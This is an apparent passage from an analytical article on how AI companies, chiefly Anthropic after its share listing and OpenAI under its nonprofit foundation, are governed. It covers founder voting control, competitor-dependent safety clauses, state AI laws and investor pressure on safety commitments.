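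This can go wrong, as it did at Meta, whose founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also holds shares with extra votes. Activist shareholders raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, but the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about it.

Anthropic's founders also need little ownership to keep control. The seven hold about 1.7 billion shares, going by Financial Express' figures, or 9% to 13% of the company, depending on whether the total includes shares promised to staff. Each has one vote in Founder LLC, so four founders with 5% to 7% of the company can decide how the LLC casts its 50.1% of the voting rights, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The arrangement starts to lapse only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. Until then, it also makes a hostile takeover or the removal of directors harder, according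 to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

I think both cases are right about what the structure does but differ over whether the founders can be trusted. The record on that is mixed. In 2026, Anthropic's leaders delayed a training run for security, but they also dropped the pledge to pause when no shareholder could force them to.

Founder control also gives no protection against new investors' demands if money runs short. The Class F share can outvote existing shareholders, but it cannot make anyone buy new shares, and a company that needs cash has to satisfy those buyers. Anthropic had more than $200 billion after its listing, so this is not yet a pressing concern. But the Irish Times expects it to burn hundreds of billions of dollars in its first two years as a listed company, in which case it could be asking investors for money again fairly soon.

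### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has more power on paper than Anthropic's trust. It appoints every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions on safety. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, state attorneys general also required the Foundation to focus on safety and security.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doubts that the Foundation will use this power against the company. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), he says that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which Altman selected. The Foundation is not known to have used its veto so far.

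The nonprofit used its power once, in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman, reportedly in part over safety. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and it could not run the company without them. Altman returned, and the directors who had worried about safety left.

In a paper with Idan Reiter, Fried compares this with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the brand in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the license of the brand's Israeli partner. Seven American states sold Unilever investments worth almost $1 billion, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. Unilever overrode the board in 2022, gave the partner permanent rights,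 and later spun off its ice cream business.

Fried and Reiter conclude that people appointed to guard a mission can damage both investors and the mission. They found only three companies that have tried this arrangement, and the pattern rests on the two other than Anthropic. It is also hard to know what OpenAI would have done if its board had never acted. Still, both cases suggest that guardians whose only power is a drastic one will either avoid using it or use it and lose.

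In June, Fried preferred Anthropic's design because he thought investors' power to remove the trust would make trustees avoid extreme decisions. By November the founders had their special share, and he told The Irish Times that the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed.

He also described how a shortage of money could weaken the Foundation. He said that if OpenAI's structure kept it from listing its shares at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. When OpenAI struggled to fill its funding round in the autumn, investors complained about its losses, not about the Foundation. There is no report that OpenAI has asked for changes.

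### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The two companies' safety frameworks let them relax their rules in response to what competitors do. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework said the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. OpenAI may have changed the wording since.

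Neither clause mentions money, but a shortage makes Anthropic's easier to invoke. A laboratory that cannot afford enough chips tends to fall behind, and Anthropic's clause no longer requires a pause once the company has lost its lead. Even without a shortage, the condition of having a lead was hard to meet in late 2026, when Epoch AI scored Anthropic's best model and OpenAI's about equally.

OpenAI's clause could also let one company's money problems weaken safety at another. If a laboratory that is running out of cash releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a rich competitor could lower its own requirements in response, even though it has no financial reason to.

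The same pressure applies to enforcing ordinary usage rules. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them, so it earns more when enforcement is slow. Not all of this is a safety matter, because breaches of commercial terms can be harmless, such as reselling access. Anthropic expects the share to fall as enforcement improves.

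### Evaluators, accords and laws

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would see more of the companies' work than outsiders do now. But the companies decide how much access to give, and one in financial trouble could reduce it. Ending the arrangement would at least be visible to outsiders, unlike a quiet cut in testing time.

On September 29 both companies and four others signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

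California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 1, 2026, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

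These laws apply to a laboratory however little money it has, but they hold it only to its own plan. California lets a laboratory rewrite its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the plan already contains a clause about competitors, a laboratory that uses the clause may not be breaking the law. The fines are also small compared with the revenue at stake. A week's delay to GPT-6 Astra would have cost OpenAI $100 million or more in revenue, so a single $1 million fine would be at most about 1% of the gain from releasing a week early. Publicity and the prospect of stricter laws may deter a laboratory more than the fine does.

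In October the Federal Trade Commission formally demanded information from Anthropic about consumer protection, data privacy and the safety and security of its products. Anthropic warned investors that the scrutiny could force it to change how it develops, tests or releases models. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that advocacy groups have separately sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A regulator's order or a court judgment would bind a company even if its founders and shareholders all objected, but both can take years.

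### What changes when a laboratory lists its shares?

A listed company has to publish its results every three months, and its investors can sue if it misleads them. OpenAI's missed targets reached the public through leaks, whereas Anthropic's next slowdown will appear in its accounts. If Anthropic claimed to have run safety tests that it had skipped, and its shares fell when this came out, shareholders could try to recover their own losses, but they could not recover anything for people the model had harmed.

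The long list of warnings in the prospectus makes such investor suits harder to win. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that new models might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. An investor who read that warning would find it hard to claim they had expected Anthropic to keep up.

Analysts also publish a forecast for each quarter's results, which gives the company a new target every three months. The founders can ignore a fall in the share price more easily than most managers can, but it reduces the value of their staff's pay.

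More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reported from the prospectus. The same share of third-quarter revenue would be over $13 billion. Anthropic would not lose all of that in a six-month pause, because many customers would keep using its older models, but they would be comparing those models with rivals' newer releases.

Anthropic has warned investors that its safeguards could make it lose ground to rivals that lack them, Yeni Şafak reported. It also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as part of staying at the frontier, according to Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. The company added that pursuing its public purpose might lead it to delay or give up opportunities. But it does not plan to slow development on its own.

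On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised in a message reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* that the company would pace training and release, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. He also said it would not bend to business or political pressure. The promise is stronger than the Responsible Scaling Policy because he attached no condition about competitors. But it is one executive's statement, and the company could abandon it without amending any policy.

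Investors do not seem to expect the promise to cost them much. Anthropic sold its shares above the proposed price range, although Axios had suggested in June that some investors might pay less because of the public benefit structure. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, took many calls from investment managers before the listing. He told The Irish Times that Anthropic would choose safety over making money, yet few of the callers had asked about the governance structure.
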